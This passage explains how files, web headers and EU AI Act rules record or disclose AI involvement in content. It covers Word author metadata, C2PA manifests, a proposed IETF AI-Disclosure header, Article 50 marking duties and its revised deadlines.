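A Word file stores the names of its creator and last editor, and an agent that works through an employee's account will usually appear under the employee's name. These fields are unsigned and easy to edit. A C2PA manifest could record the agent's part more reliably in file types that support one.

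An individual's 2025 proposal to the IETF would add an `AI-Disclosure` header for web pages. The header has separate values for content that AI modified, content that AI originated, and content that a machine generated with little or no human involvement. These values come closest to separating reviewed drafts from unreviewed output, but the header describes a whole page and is lost when someone copies the text.

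### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable way. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input, as well as some authorised law-enforcement uses. Organisations that use AI must also disclose deepfakes. They must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The assistant's private email to the supplier would fall outside the disclosure rule for published text, but the model's provider could still have to mark it.

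The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to add machine-readable marks, so the deadline for an older product depends on the amended law. Under the December 2025 first draft of a voluntary code of practice, providers would combine signed metadata with invisible watermarks, because neither method is reliable enough alone. Both methods would be as hard to apply to a two-line email as to the research agent's summary.
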